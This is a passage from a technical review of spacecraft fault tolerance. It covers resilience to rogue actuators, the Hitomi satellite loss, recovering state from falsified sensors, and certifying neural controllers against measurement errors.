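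The paper's theorem gives a contraction bound like the earlier one, assuming a limited learning error and a limited added disturbance. Exceeding this bound would mean that an assumption had failed, so a detector based on it would raise no false alarms while the assumptions held. It would miss any fault that stayed within the bound. For the simulations, Kumar and colleagues instead chose a threshold of 0.25 metres by experiment and left the use of the theoretical bound to future work. No theorem shows that the craft recovers once the matrix has changed.

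### Faults that nobody listed

A residual test needs only a model of the healthy craft, so it can detect faults that nobody has thought of. But s-FEAST can isolate only the faults on its list, because its probabilities always add up to 100 per cent over that list. Suppose the list contains only a healthy and a dead thruster, and the real one delivers 40 per cent of its normal thrust. Its burns look slightly more like those of a dead thruster, so after ten burns of the size used above, with average noise, s-FEAST assigns a probability of 98 per cent to "dead".

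A second residual test can expose such an error. If the thruster were really dead, the remaining difference between prediction and measurement would average zero. Here it averages 0.8 times the noise, which is hard to see in one burn but reaches five standard deviations when averaged over 40. The software can then report an unknown fault and switch to a backup controller or safe mode. Designers could also lengthen the list of faults, but each added fault needs its own filter. Ragan suggests replacing the list with continuous ranges. The matrix that Kumar and colleagues fit covers any level of effectiveness and, in principle, a thruster that pushes in a slightly wrong direction, though they tested only weak thrusters. A matrix of this kind cannot describe a thruster that works only when it is warm.

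Designers can instead define the fault set F by its effects. For example, the one-axis satellite with its simple controller stays within one degree of its target under any constant torque below 35 µN·m. The magnetic torque accounts for 20 µN·m of that, so the satellite can tolerate any fault that causes a constant torque error of up to 14 µN·m, as long as the wheel has spare momentum capacity. Any larger constant error trips the averaged residual test within 50 seconds, except in fewer than one case in a million. What happens after the alarm depends on the backup. Neither result holds if the gyroscope is the faulty part, because both the controller and the test rely on it.

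## Actuators that work against the controller

A software failure caused the Nauka misfire in July 2021, after the Russian module had docked with the International Space Station. According to Padmanabhan and Ornik (2025) in *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority*, the station tilted by up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. Other thrusters on the station eventually pushed back and, according to Bouvier and Ornik, kept doing so until Nauka ran out of fuel.

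The formula η·u + c from the previous section describes a weak, dead or stuck actuator with two numbers that stay constant or change slowly. Nauka's fault was a loss of control authority, in which η is zero and c becomes a signal w(t) that can take any value in the actuator's full range at any moment, as if an opponent had chosen it. Bouvier and Ornik argue that the usual methods fail here because robust control needs disturbances much smaller than the commands, and adaptive control needs time to estimate a number before it changes. They therefore give the controller readings from a sensor on every actuator, so it knows w up to the present but not its future.

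### Cancelling the push with something to spare

The simplest model is

x' = B·u + C·w

Here x can be a velocity or a turning rate. Each column of B is the push of one working actuator at full strength, and each column of C is the push of a lost one. The entries of u and w lie between −1 and 1. Engineers call such a system driftless because x stays constant when u and w are zero.

To be resilient in Bouvier and Ornik's sense, the craft must still be able to reach every target, whatever w does. The controller therefore spends part of its authority on cancelling w and moves the craft with the rest. Let Z be the set of pushes that are still available whatever w does:

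Z = { z : the working actuators can produce z − C·w for every allowed w }

The driftless system is resilient exactly when Z contains a push in every direction, however small. If the working actuators can cancel w but have no capacity left over, the craft can hold its velocity but not change it.

Even a resilient craft may become very slow. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, measure this with two times. T_N is the shortest time in which the healthy craft can reach a target, and T_M is the shortest time for the damaged craft when w delays it as much as possible. Quantitative resilience is the worst ratio over all targets:

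r_q = min T_N / T_M

A value of 0.5 means that, at worst, a manoeuvre takes twice as long. Computing r_q directly requires four nested optimizations, but a geometric theorem in the paper makes most of that computation unnecessary. When the craft has lost one actuator, the worst direction is the one in which that actuator pushes.

This gives a rule that fits on one line. Let S be the strongest push that the working actuators can jointly produce in that direction, in units of the lost actuator's own full push. The healthy craft has S + 1 units available, a dead actuator leaves S, and a hostile one leaves S − 1. Therefore

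worst slowdown = (S + 1) / (S − 1)

### Thrusters on one axis, wheels on three

A spacecraft with four equal thrusters on one axis, each able to push both ways, keeps three quarters of its thrust if one fails. If one instead pushes against the controller at full thrust, a second has to cancel it. Only half the thrust remains, so a change of velocity takes twice as long as with all four working. If the craft had only two thrusters, the working one would use all its thrust to cancel the other.

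Suppose that the docking craft from the earlier sections gets its braking acceleration of 0.01 m/s² from four such thrusters. At 1 m/s, it needs 50 metres to stop when all four work, 67 metres if one is dead and 100 metres if one pushes the wrong way at full thrust. This last fault halves the braking acceleration, as the earlier brake fault did, so a safety filter can allow for it in the same way, by assuming 0.005 m/s².

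The factor of two applies to changes of velocity. Moving a given distance from rest to rest takes only 1.41 times as long, because the time depends on the square root of the acceleration. *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators* (2021) extends the method to such systems, where the actuators act on x through several integrations, and to actuators that push harder one way than the other.

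Many satellites carry four reaction wheels with axes along the edges of a pyramid. In a symmetric pyramid, the wheel axes satisfy

b4 = b1 − b2 + b3

A satellite with one dead wheel can still produce torque about every axis, and no change of turning rate takes more than twice as long as with all four wheels. Suppose instead that wheel 4 pushes at full torque without being commanded to. Since b1, b2 and b3 point in independent directions, only one combination of the other wheels cancels it, with wheels 1 and 3 pushing backwards and wheel 2 forwards, all at full torque. The other three wheels together can produce exactly one wheel's torque in the direction of wheel 4, so S is 1 and the pyramid is no better off than the craft with two thrusters. If the satellite was turning when the fault began, stopping is not guaranteed, and even InnoCube's magnetic torque of 20 micronewton-metres (µN·m) would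 be too much for the wheels to counter.

Rearranging the four wheels does not help. For any two of them, there is an axis at right angles to both, and only the other two wheels have any effect about that axis. To survive the loss of either one, each would have to be stronger than the other, which is impossible. Resilience about all three axes therefore requires at least five wheels. The table shows the worst slowdown for wheels spaced evenly around a cone, which does not depend on the cone's angle.

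| Actuators | S | One dead | One hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thrusters on one axis | 1 | 2 times | no limit |
| Four thrusters on one axis | 3 | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| Four wheels (pyramid) | 1 | 2 times | no limit |
| Five wheels on a cone | 1.24 | 1.81 times | 9.5 times |
| Six wheels on a cone | 1.67 | 1.6 times | 4 times |

A fifth wheel makes the satellite formally resilient but leaves it almost ten times slower in the worst direction. An independent power switch for each wheel may help more than an extra wheel, because it can turn a wheel that works against the controller into one that does nothing. The switches reduce the pyramid's slowdown from unlimited to a factor of two, provided that they work and that an operator or software can identify which wheel to switch off.

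The model also leaves out the wheels' top speed. With InnoCube's figures, a wheel working against the controller that starts from rest reaches top speed after 15 seconds and can then apply no more torque in that direction. By then the three wheels that cancelled it are at their limits too, and they can turn the satellite only about axes that allow them to slow down. A misfiring thruster can keep pushing until its fuel runs out.

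### Systems that drift

Most spacecraft motion continues without any push, so the model becomes x' = A·x + B·u + C·w, where A·x is the drift. Suppose that after cancelling w, the controller can still change an angle by 0.05 degrees per second, and that the angle grows on its own by a tenth of its value per second. Beyond 0.5 degrees, the drift is faster than the correction and the angle never returns to zero. If the angle instead shrinks on its own at the same rate, it always returns to zero, but the controller can never move it from there to a target beyond 0.5 degrees.

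Bouvier and Ornik prove both effects in general. When Z contains pushes in every direction, the controller can return the state to zero from anywhere if and only if no part of the drift grows exponentially. Reaching every target also requires that no part decay exponentially. The relative motion of two craft in neighbouring circular orbits meets both conditions because its linear model contains only steady drift and oscillation.

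In orbit, however, Z cannot contain pushes in every direction of the full state, because thrusters directly change velocity but not position. For such systems, Bouvier and Ornik also require that the drift carry the remaining pushes into every other part of the state, as velocity turns into distance, and that the controller be able to push both ways along any direction in which it can push at all.

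The exact slowdown is much harder to find with drift, because it requires solving a differential game whose equation is usually intractable. Bouvier and Ornik instead bound the two reach times with Lyapunov functions. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (2022) uses such bounds to find a number b below r_q. This guarantees that the damaged system takes less than 1/b times as long as the healthy one.

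### Inspecting a satellite with a rogue thruster

No controller can cancel a push at the instant it begins. Bouvier, Panag and colleagues (2023) study this delay in *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators*, using a simulated inspection mission. A 600-kilogram craft with five 90-millinewton electric thrusters flies around another satellite. It stops at points 80 metres from the target, takes 90 minutes to move between them and must stay outside a 50-metre sphere. Reaction wheels turn the craft to keep its camera pointed at the target. The thrusters turn with it, which makes the equations nonlinear. The proof handles this by counting only the push that remains available equally in all directions, which rotation does not change.

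Four of the five thrusters push diagonally, in opposite pairs, and each can push only one way. The fifth pushes straight back. If the fifth works against the controller, the other four can cancel it and still have 29 per cent of a thruster's push left in any direction, more than 800 times what the planned path requires. If a diagonal thruster is lost, the craft can't follow the path, even if the lost thruster never fires, because no combination of the others pushes in its direction. The guarantee therefore covers only the fifth thruster.

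With a delay of τ seconds, the controller cancels the thrust that the rogue thruster produced τ seconds ago. If that thrust can change by at most a fraction L of its full range per second, the uncancelled part is at most L·τ. For L = 0.1 and τ = 0.2 seconds, that is 2 per cent of full thrust. The controller also predicts the craft's present state from the delayed measurements and steers the predicted state towards the planned path. The theorem bounds the tracking error by a value that grows with L·τ, as long as the steering and the planned thrust together fit within the 29 per cent.

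The delay also rules out a simpler controller that relies on exact cancellation. By the end of those τ seconds, the unwanted velocity has already displaced the spacecraft. No thrust can reverse that displacement instantly, so the controller needs feedback.

The table gives the simulation results. "Smooth" thrust stays within the limit L = 0.1, and "on-off" thrust jumps between its extremes. The last column shows how much more fuel the working thrusters used than the rogue thruster and the planned path combined.

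| Rogue thrust | Share of full thrust | Delay | Largest position error | Extra fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1% | 0.2 s | 1 mm | 7% |
| Smooth | 1% | 8 s | 4 mm | 13% |
| Smooth | 1% | 10 s | 3.1 m | 41,130% |
| On-off | 1% | 1 s | 6 mm | 6% |
| On-off | 1% | 8 s | 19 mm | 31% |
| Smooth | 100% | 2 s | 0.29 m | 5% |
| On-off | 100% | 1 s | 0.51 m | 3% |

With the tuning used, the theorem covers only the first row, and even there the largest simulated deviation in position and velocity combined was seven times the guaranteed limit. Bouvier and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt stops at the inspection points, which their discrete-time simulation does not capture well. In the other rows, the controller keeps working far beyond the conditions its proof covers, then fails suddenly. At full thrust, the craft left its path when the delay rose from 2 to 3 seconds for smooth thrust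 and from 1 to 2 seconds for on-off thrust.

The team concludes from these runs that the craft completes its inspection for any rogue thrust as long as the delay is below one second. They also say that at full thrust the craft would run out of fuel first, since the rogue thruster would burn 342 kilograms and the others 360. Those masses can't be right for these thrusters. A 90-millinewton thruster delivers about 2,400 newton-seconds over the 7.5-hour mission. Using 342 kilograms for that would mean expelling propellant at about 7 metres per second, while electric thrusters of this type reach more than 10 kilometres per second. This error undermines the warning about running out of fuel but doesn't affect the relative figures in the table.

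The delays are tolerable because the thrusters are weak. One second of uncancelled full thrust changes the craft's speed by about 0.2 millimetres per second. By contrast, the misfiring thruster imagined earlier for InnoCube would have the satellite turning at 2 degrees per second after one second.

### The cost of pushing back

A craft that has time to spare may still run out of fuel or power. *Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Padmanabhan and Ornik, 2024) therefore fixes the time and compares the energy. Energy here means the square of each actuator's output, added up over time and over all actuators, including the rogue one. Padmanabhan and Ornik prove that for a driftless system, the command that uses the least energy is constant.

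Suppose the craft with four thrusters must accelerate at a quarter of its maximum. With all four working, it runs each at 25 per cent and uses 0.25 units per second, if each thruster's use is measured as the square of its thrust. If one faulty thruster pushes the wrong way at full strength, the other three must run at 67 per cent. They use 1.33 units per second and the faulty one uses 1, for a total of 2.33, about nine times as much. Actual fuel use is closer to proportional to thrust, and by that measure the total triples.

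The ratio is even worse for smaller tasks. A healthy craft that only has to keep its velocity uses nothing, while the damaged one has to burn fuel all the time. For this reason, the 2024 paper considers only starting states at least a given distance from the target. The 2025 paper on nonlinear systems measures the difference in energy instead of the ratio, over all starting states within a given distance R:

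r_A = max (worst-case energy after the fault − energy when healthy)

No general formula is known for the minimum-energy command in nonlinear systems. Padmanabhan and Ornik assume this command is constant, as it is for driftless systems, and bound r_A for the loss of one actuator. They test the bound on an invented two-state, two-input system. For R = 5 and a time of one second, the bound is about 2,640 units, 3.9 per cent above their worst-case estimate of 2,540.

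That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers assume a constant command and comparing them does not test that assumption. The example also breaks the paper's input limits. Two inputs that never exceed 1 can use at most 2 units of energy in one second, so no admissible command could use 2,540. The large values seem to come from a bound on the nonlinear terms that grows exponentially with time. For a spacecraft, the driftless result is a sounder basis for a fuel reserve, at least for manoeuvres short enough that drift has little effect.

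### When the premises fail

All the limits above assume that the controller can read w in real time. A reaction wheel usually has a speed sensor, from which software can calculate the wheel's torque. Thrusters rarely have thrust sensors, but software can estimate their effect from the craft's motion. The residual from the previous section measures the total unexplained torque, and the controller does not need to know which actuator causes this torque in order to cancel it. With InnoCube's gyroscope noise of 7 µN·m, one check can measure the rogue thruster's 1,500 µN·m to within about half a per cent, with a delay of roughly a second.

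A false reading does more damage than a missing one. Suppose an intruder controls one of the four thrusters and its sensor. The thruster pushes forwards at full strength while the sensor reports a full push backwards. The controller then adds a forward push to cancel the reported one, which doubles the unwanted acceleration. An intruder who can take over an actuator's electronics may well be able to falsify its readings too, so a sensor elsewhere on the craft is a safer source.

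The limits on w matter most when the margin is small. If a broken pressure regulator gives the rogue thruster 20 per cent more thrust than it had when healthy, the four-thruster craft slows down by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2. A five-wheel satellite would lose nearly all its margin if a rogue wheel delivered 20 per cent more torque than designed.

Whether a system is resilient also depends on the type of limit. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020) limits the total energy of each signal instead of its peak. Its test requires B·Bᵀ − C·Cᵀ to be positive definite for every actuator that might be lost. On one axis, this agrees with the examples above, since four thrusters pass and two fail. On three axes, a system needs at least seven actuators to pass, compared with five under peak limits. Real wheels and thrusters have both a peak and a total limit, so a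 designer has to decide which one an opponent would reach first.

The third premise is that the dynamics are linear. This is a good approximation for two craft flying close together and for a satellite that turns slowly, but not for a tumbling satellite, whose axes are strongly coupled. In the inspection study, every thruster points through the centre of mass, so a misfire pushes the craft without turning it, whereas Nauka's thrusters turned the station. Bouvier and colleagues leave models that combine position and attitude to future work, so the theory does not yet cover accidents like Nauka's, which motivated it.

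### What a learned controller can and cannot change

The definitions of resilience and of T_M already cover every possible command signal, including a neural network's output. If the working actuators can't cancel a hostile actuator, more training will not change that. An engineer whose trained policy for the four-wheel pyramid fails against a fully hostile wheel should therefore check the hardware before checking the network.

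When the hardware leaves a margin, T_M gives a scale for judging a policy. With 0.01 m/s² of acceleration from four thrusters, a velocity change of 1 m/s takes at least 100 seconds when the craft is healthy and 200 seconds against the worst hostile thruster. A policy that needs 250 seconds achieves 80 per cent of the best possible performance. If a policy finishes in 150 seconds, the simulated opponent was weaker than the worst case, and the test has to be repeated with a stronger opponent. Finishing in exactly 200 seconds against constant full opposition does not prove that the policy will do as well against every opponent, because a thruster that switches unpredictably may exploit the policy's delay.

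The comparison is fair only if the policy receives w, or an estimate of it, as input. A network that has to infer w from the craft's motion must solve a harder problem than the one T_M describes, and it may fall short of the limit however well it is trained.

A theorem by Otomar Hájek, which Bouvier and Ornik use, also suggests a way to build such a controller. It shows that a linear craft with a hostile actuator can reach zero in a given time exactly when a craft with no hostile actuator, limited to the pushes in Z, can do so. A network could therefore learn to fly the weaker craft without any opponent in the simulator. In flight, a separate step would read w and calculate the commands that produce z − C·w, much as control allocation does for a dead wheel. Any proof about the network and the weaker craft would then also apply to the craft with the hostile actuator, as long as the readings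 are correct and the delay is negligible. The network would also learn to brake early enough for the remaining control authority.

No published learned controller appears to use this construction or to have been scored against T_M or r_q. The inspection craft's controller is an explicit formula, and Bouvier and Ornik's main examples are a fighter jet and a temperature control system. Training against a simulated opponent (covered in a later section) is common, but without these limits its results don't show whether a failure comes from the policy or the actuators.

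## Sensors that fail or lie

When an actuator fails, the spacecraft does not move as the controller commanded. The sensors still measure the resulting error, so feedback can reduce it. A sensor fault removes this protection because the controller responds correctly to false measurements, and so introduces an error into the spacecraft's motion.

### The loss of Hitomi

Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne Japanese X-ray observatory, broke apart on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch. It cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*. JAXA's official investigation, the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), considers a broken gyroscope very unlikely. The software that combined the sensor readings produced a false rotation rate.

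Gyroscopes measure the turning rate with a small, nearly constant error called a bias. Hitomi's software estimated this bias with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs a model's prediction against new measurements, in this case from a star tracker. After each manoeuvre, the software reset the filter and gave it a high gain so that observations could resume quickly. The estimated bias then rose briefly and settled as more star data arrived. On 26 March, however, the star tracker dropped out just after the reset, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour when the real bias was about 0.3 degrees per hour.

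The software therefore calculated that the satellite was turning when it was motionless. The reaction wheels tried to counter this rotation, which set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees per hour. Within three minutes, the attitude estimate was off by more than one degree. When the star tracker resumed, its readings were correct, but the software rejected them all because it treated any disagreement above one degree as a star tracker error.

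Other safeguards relied on the same estimate. Hitomi had a Sun sensor, but the check that should have triggered safe mode used the estimated attitude. The designers had worried that the Sun sensor's narrow field of view would cause unnecessary safe modes and reduce observing time. Almost six hours later, the side that should have stayed within 30 degrees of the Sun was pointing about 123 degrees away from it. The magnetorquers, which also used the wrong attitude, failed to slow the wheels. As the wheels reached their limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. Four weeks earlier, operators had uploaded thruster settings with sign errors, so the thrusters spun the satellite faster until its solar panels broke off. JAXA had no telemetry for the first hours and reconstructed parts of this sequence by simulation.

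The rule that rejected the star tracker existed because star trackers occasionally produce noisy readings, while gyroscopes are accurate over short periods. But with only two sources of attitude data, a fixed rule about which one to trust will be wrong whenever the trusted one fails.

### How many sensors may be false

Suppose each of p sensors measures the whole state without noise, but up to s of them may report anything. If p = 2s, half the sensors can report one state and half another. Either half could be wrong, and the data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which state is real.

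One more sensor breaks the tie. With 2s + 1 sensors, at least s + 1 are honest and report the true state, while any other state can have at most s reports in its favour. Software can therefore recover the state if and only if

p ≥ 2s + 1

A controller with three gyroscopes on the same axis can tolerate one false reading by following the majority. If the satellite is at rest and one gyroscope reads 0.76 degrees per second, the error that InnoCube's team found on one axis, the other two still correctly read zero. If two gyroscopes read 0.76, the controller follows them and sets the satellite turning. Majority voting needs five gyroscopes to tolerate two false ones.

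If up to s sensors can be false, detecting a fault takes only s + 1, because at least one is correct and any false reading will disagree with it. Hitomi's two sources could reveal a fault but not locate it. The software could have responded to a lasting disagreement by using the Sun sensor to turn the spacecraft toward the Sun, without deciding which source was right.

### What each sensor can see

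Most sensors measure only part of the state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe such a system by

x(k+1) = A·x(k)
y_i(k) = C_i·x(k) + e_i(k)

Here y_i is the reading of sensor i and C_i describes what that sensor measures. The error e_i is zero if the sensor reports correctly and can take any value otherwise. The equations leave out the controller's commands because their effect is known and software can subtract it.

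In general, whether the state can be recovered depends on what the remaining sensors measure, rather than on how many sensors there are. A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that the state can be recovered with up to s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed, a property it calls 2s-sparse observability.

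The proof uses the same tie as before. If the condition fails, there are two different states that at most 2s sensors can tell apart. These sensors can be split into two groups of at most s. One group reports what it would measure in the first state, and the other reports what it would measure in the second. The remaining sensors' readings fit both states, so either group may be the false one.

A satellite with three gyroscopes and two star trackers on one axis, whose state consists of an angle and a turning rate, cannot tolerate even one false sensor. The gyroscopes alone give the rate but not the angle, so if the trackers differ by a constant 10 degrees, the gyroscope readings are consistent with both. A third star tracker solves the problem, even without the gyroscopes, because the changing angle also reveals the rate. Software that remembers the angle from before the fault has another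 reference, but on Hitomi the error was in the remembered estimate.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that for almost all matrices A and C, software can recover the state whenever fewer than half of the sensors are false. The result may not hold for matrices whose entries have a special pattern, such as a gyroscope's entry for the angle, which is exactly zero. Measurements beyond the first n steps, where n is the number of state variables, never increase the number of false sensors that software can correct.

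The theory assumes that the same sensors give false readings throughout these steps. That is reasonable for an intruder who needs time to take over each sensor, but less reasonable for radiation that disturbs one sensor and then another.

One theorem shows that if any controller can stabilize a linear system despite false sensor readings, an estimator can also recover the system's state. A designer therefore loses nothing by building an estimator that withstands false readings and placing an ordinary controller behind it. A learned controller can take the estimator's output as its input, so it does not have to learn which sensors to trust. The theorem covers only linear systems, although *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition of sparse observability to nonlinear ones.

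### The cost of the search and the effect of noise

To find the false sensors, software can look for the smallest set whose removal leaves consistent data. With 11 sensors, of which 5 may be false, there are 462 sets of five to try, and with 31 sensors, of which 15 may be false, there are about 300 million sets of fifteen. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Even checking whether a system is sparse observable is hard in general.

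The search becomes easy if at least 2s + 1 sensors can each observe every mode of the motion, because software can then solve for each mode separately. On the one-axis satellite, only star trackers can do so, so the condition again requires three trackers for one false sensor. A single satellite rarely has enough sensors for computing time to matter.

Fawzi and colleagues avoid the full search by minimizing the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of false sensors. This problem is convex, so computers can solve it quickly. For three gyroscopes, the method selects the middle reading. In some systems it corrects fewer false sensors than the full search, because one sensor with large readings can outweigh several with small ones.

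With noise, honest sensors no longer agree exactly, but the middle reading still works if the noise has a known limit. For example, if one of three star trackers is false, the other two may each be accurate to 0.1 degrees. The middle reading then either comes from an honest tracker or falls between the two honest readings, so it is also accurate to 0.1 degrees, whatever the false tracker reports.

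Gaussian noise has no such limit. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) run a Kalman filter on subsets of the sensors, each leaving out as many as may be false. They accept a subset if its readings match the estimate made from them over a long enough window. They also prove that no estimator, even one given the list of false sensors, can guarantee a smaller error than the least favourable set of uncorrupted sensors allows. If one of three equally good gyroscopes is false, the estimator can average only two readings instead of three, which raises the noise in the average by 22 per cent.

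The window matters because small errors can be dangerous. Hitomi's false rate was only 0.006 degrees per second, but it lasted for hours. The noise on a single gyroscope reading in the earlier residual example was slightly larger than that rate. If one of three such gyroscopes acquired Hitomi's error, software would have to average the readings for about a minute before the faulty gyroscope differed from another by five times the remaining noise. A satellite that followed the faulty gyroscope would turn by less than 0.4 degrees in that minute.

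### One cause, several false sensors

The number s is an assumption that often depends on sensors failing independently. Suppose each of three gyroscopes has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a mission. The chance that at least two fail is then 0.03 per cent. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance of an event that corrupts all three, the chance of losing the majority rises about eighteenfold, to 0.53 per cent. With two additional gyroscopes of the same type, independent failures would be very unlikely to disable a majority, but the shared event would keep the total at 0.5 per cent.

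Radiation can disrupt more than one sensor at once. A solar storm can put false bright spots in every star tracker's image, and one flipped bit in a shared processor can corrupt readings from several sensors. Sensors that run identical software also fail in the same way. An intruder who controls the link that carries all the measurements effectively controls every sensor. The number of compromised sensors, s, then equals the total, p, and voting cannot help.

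Hitomi had two star trackers but used only one on 26 March, the day tracking dropped out. JAXA lists 19 earlier tracking irregularities and found no significant difference between the two units. It attributes the dropout to too few bright stars passing a default threshold, which engineers had planned to adjust later. The second tracker might still have helped, because it pointed at a different part of the sky, but it could not protect against a threshold that was wrong for both.

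For the limit of 2s + 1, designers should therefore count independent causes of failure, not devices. Three star trackers with the same software count as one sensor if the software is the likely cause of failure. A star tracker, a Sun sensor and a magnetometer share fewer causes of failure, but they measure different things, which the test for sparse observability has to take into account. The shared estimate that disabled Hitomi's Sun check would also count as a common cause. JAXA suggests, for example, a Sun sensor with a wider view whose check doesn't depend on that estimate.

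### False signals that leave no residual

The residual tests described earlier compare a measurement with a model's prediction, so they cannot detect a false signal that matches a motion the model allows. For example, a constant offset in a satellite's only star tracker looks the same as the satellite pointing in a slightly different direction. An offset present from the start never produces a residual, so lowering the threshold does not help.

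Some systems can also move internally while their measured outputs stay at zero. Engineers call this hidden motion the zero dynamics. If it is unstable, a suitable false input can make it grow while the measurements look normal. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier research showed that zero dynamics determine whether such stealthy attacks exist.

Adding a sensor that measures the hidden motion helps with this problem, but a more sensitive detector doesn't, because the existing measurements contain nothing for it to detect. To catch an intruder who replays old measurements, the controller can add small random commands and check that their effects appear in the data. This check doesn't reveal a constant offset, because the satellite responds to the commands in the same way whichever direction it is pointing.

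### A docking spacecraft that rejects false measurements

Wittal and Czernec (2025) simulated a tug that delivers cargo to NASA's Gateway, a space station designed for lunar orbit. Sixteen thrusters steer the tug from 10 kilometres away to a docking port, which it should reach at 15 centimetres per second. An unscented Kalman filter estimates the tug's position, attitude and velocities. "Unscented" means that the filter passes a set of sample states through the nonlinear equations instead of approximating them with linear ones.

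The modification checks each measurement before the filter uses it. If the measurement differs from the prediction by more than 3.9 standard deviations of the sensor's noise (1.3 times the common 3-sigma limit), the software flags the sensor and replaces the measurement with the predicted value plus simulated noise. Gaussian noise alone exceeds this threshold about once in 10,000 checks.

The study compares three cases. Without false data, the tug docks using around 100 kilograms of propellant. In the other two cases, a false signal added to the velocity measurements oscillates and doubles in size about every 55 seconds. Without the check, the tug starts to spin, wastes propellant and leaves its path. With the check, it ignores the false measurements and docks at the intended speed. The software also flags some healthy measurements, but not enough to prevent docking.

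The result shows that a simple check can save a docking from large false signals, at least in simulation. Wittal and Czernec call the false signal a zero-dynamics attack, a kind they describe as causing no apparent change in a system's output. But the signal they tested soon becomes much larger than the noise, so the study does not test the check against the stealthy signals that motivated it.

Smaller errors can also pass, because the threshold for the velocity measurement is 0.39 metres per second, more than twice the docking speed. The threshold is this high because the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The Kalman filter would limit the effect of a constant error below the threshold by weighing the faulty measurement against the prediction and the position measurements, but the study does not measure how well this works.

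The check also has the weakness that destroyed Hitomi, because it treats the prediction as right and the measurement as wrong. If the prediction drifts far enough, the software will flag a working sensor, replace its readings with predictions and so discard the evidence that the prediction is wrong. A time limit on rejections would reduce this risk. After rejecting a sensor for several minutes, the software could stop the approach and compare other sensors. Hitomi's designers had discussed an automatic alarm for a star tracker whose data were not being used, but they left the monitoring to ground operators and did not explain it clearly enough.

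The tug uses a classical controller with hand-written equations. Wittal and Czernec state that the combined controller and filter still need a stability proof. The check could also sit in front of a neural network, because it uses only the measurements and the model.

### Networks that use camera images

A camera can replace several other sensors during docking. A network estimates the target's pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera) from an image, and a second network or a classical controller uses the pose to steer. The camera and its network count as one sensor under the counting rule. Running two different networks on the same image protects against errors in one network but not against a false image.

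Small changes to many pixels of an image, chosen to mislead a particular network, can also alter its output, although a person would hardly notice them. A gyroscope has no equivalent error. Researchers first studied such changes mainly for networks that classify images. Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems*, examined them for spacecraft pose estimation, where the output is a set of numbers and an error can have any size. Of the three ways they compared to generate the altered images, an optimization method worked better than following the network's gradient step by step or training another network to produce the changes. They also considered defences and concluded that the pose network remained vulnerable.

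These results show that a pose network's accuracy on ordinary test images is no evidence of its accuracy on images chosen to mislead the network, so a safety filter cannot take its error bound from ordinary tests. Because the results are four years old, they cannot show how vulnerable today's pose networks are.

A second sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as a laser rangefinder, makes an attack harder because the opponent has to deceive both. The spacecraft's own motion provides another check. If the estimated distance jumps by 3 metres in a second while the craft approaches at 20 centimetres per second, something is wrong with the estimate. But a false image sequence that shows a plausible approach would pass this check.

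### Limits on how far the command can change

Redundancy protects against a few sensors that may report anything. When every sensor may have a small error, engineers can instead try to prove that the controller's command changes only a little. Such a proof, called a certificate, limits how much a given network's command can change when a given measurement is off by at most δ.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. Take a network that receives a measured pointing error y in degrees and commands a turning rate in degrees per second. It has two neurons:

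h1 = max(0, y + 2)
h2 = max(0, y + 3)
u = −0.3·h1 + 0.2·h2

For errors above −2 degrees, this network is equivalent to the simple law u = −0.1·y. Suppose the sensor reads 2 degrees and may be wrong by up to 0.1. Then h1 lies between 3.9 and 4.1, and h2 between 4.9 and 5.1. Combining their least favourable values gives a command between −0.25 and −0.15 degrees per second, so the measurement error changes the command by at most 0.05.

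The real change is at most 0.01. The interval method overestimates it fivefold because it allows h1 to be high while h2 is low, although both rise and fall together. The solvers described earlier give tighter bounds but take longer.

Randomized smoothing works for a network of any size because it does not look inside. The software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the measurement many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and averages the commands. Averaging makes abrupt changes gradual. If the commands always lie between u_min and u_max and the noise is Gaussian, the average changes by at most

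0.4·(u_max − u_min)·δ/σ

If commands range from −0.5 to 0.5 degrees per second and the added noise is 0.5 degrees, a measurement error of 0.1 degrees can change the average command by at most 0.08 degrees per second. More noise lowers this limit but also makes the controller's response more gradual, so a network that brakes sharply at a certain angle would brake gradually instead.

The average over 1,000 runs may differ from the true average by up to another 0.06 degrees per second, at 99.9 per cent confidence. InnoCube's processor needs 38 milliseconds per run, so it would take 38 seconds to compute a single command. The faster Unibap processor from the filter tests ran its network in 0.025 milliseconds, so 1,000 runs of that network would take about 25 milliseconds.

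For images, the limit soon becomes useless. In the formula, δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels. If each of 10,000 pixels changes by 1 per cent of the brightness range, which is almost invisible, δ is 1. With added noise (σ) of 25 per cent of the brightness range on every pixel, δ/σ is 4, and the formula allows the command to change by its entire range.

Exact solvers face a similar gap. In the 2026 verification competition described earlier, no network in a control loop had more than 12 inputs. A certificate is therefore realistic today for a small network that receives angles, rates and distances, but much less so for one that receives a camera image. Designers can have one network estimate the pose from the image and a small certified network steer, but the steering network's certificate then depends on a maximum pose error that nobody has proved.

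### From one decision to a whole flight

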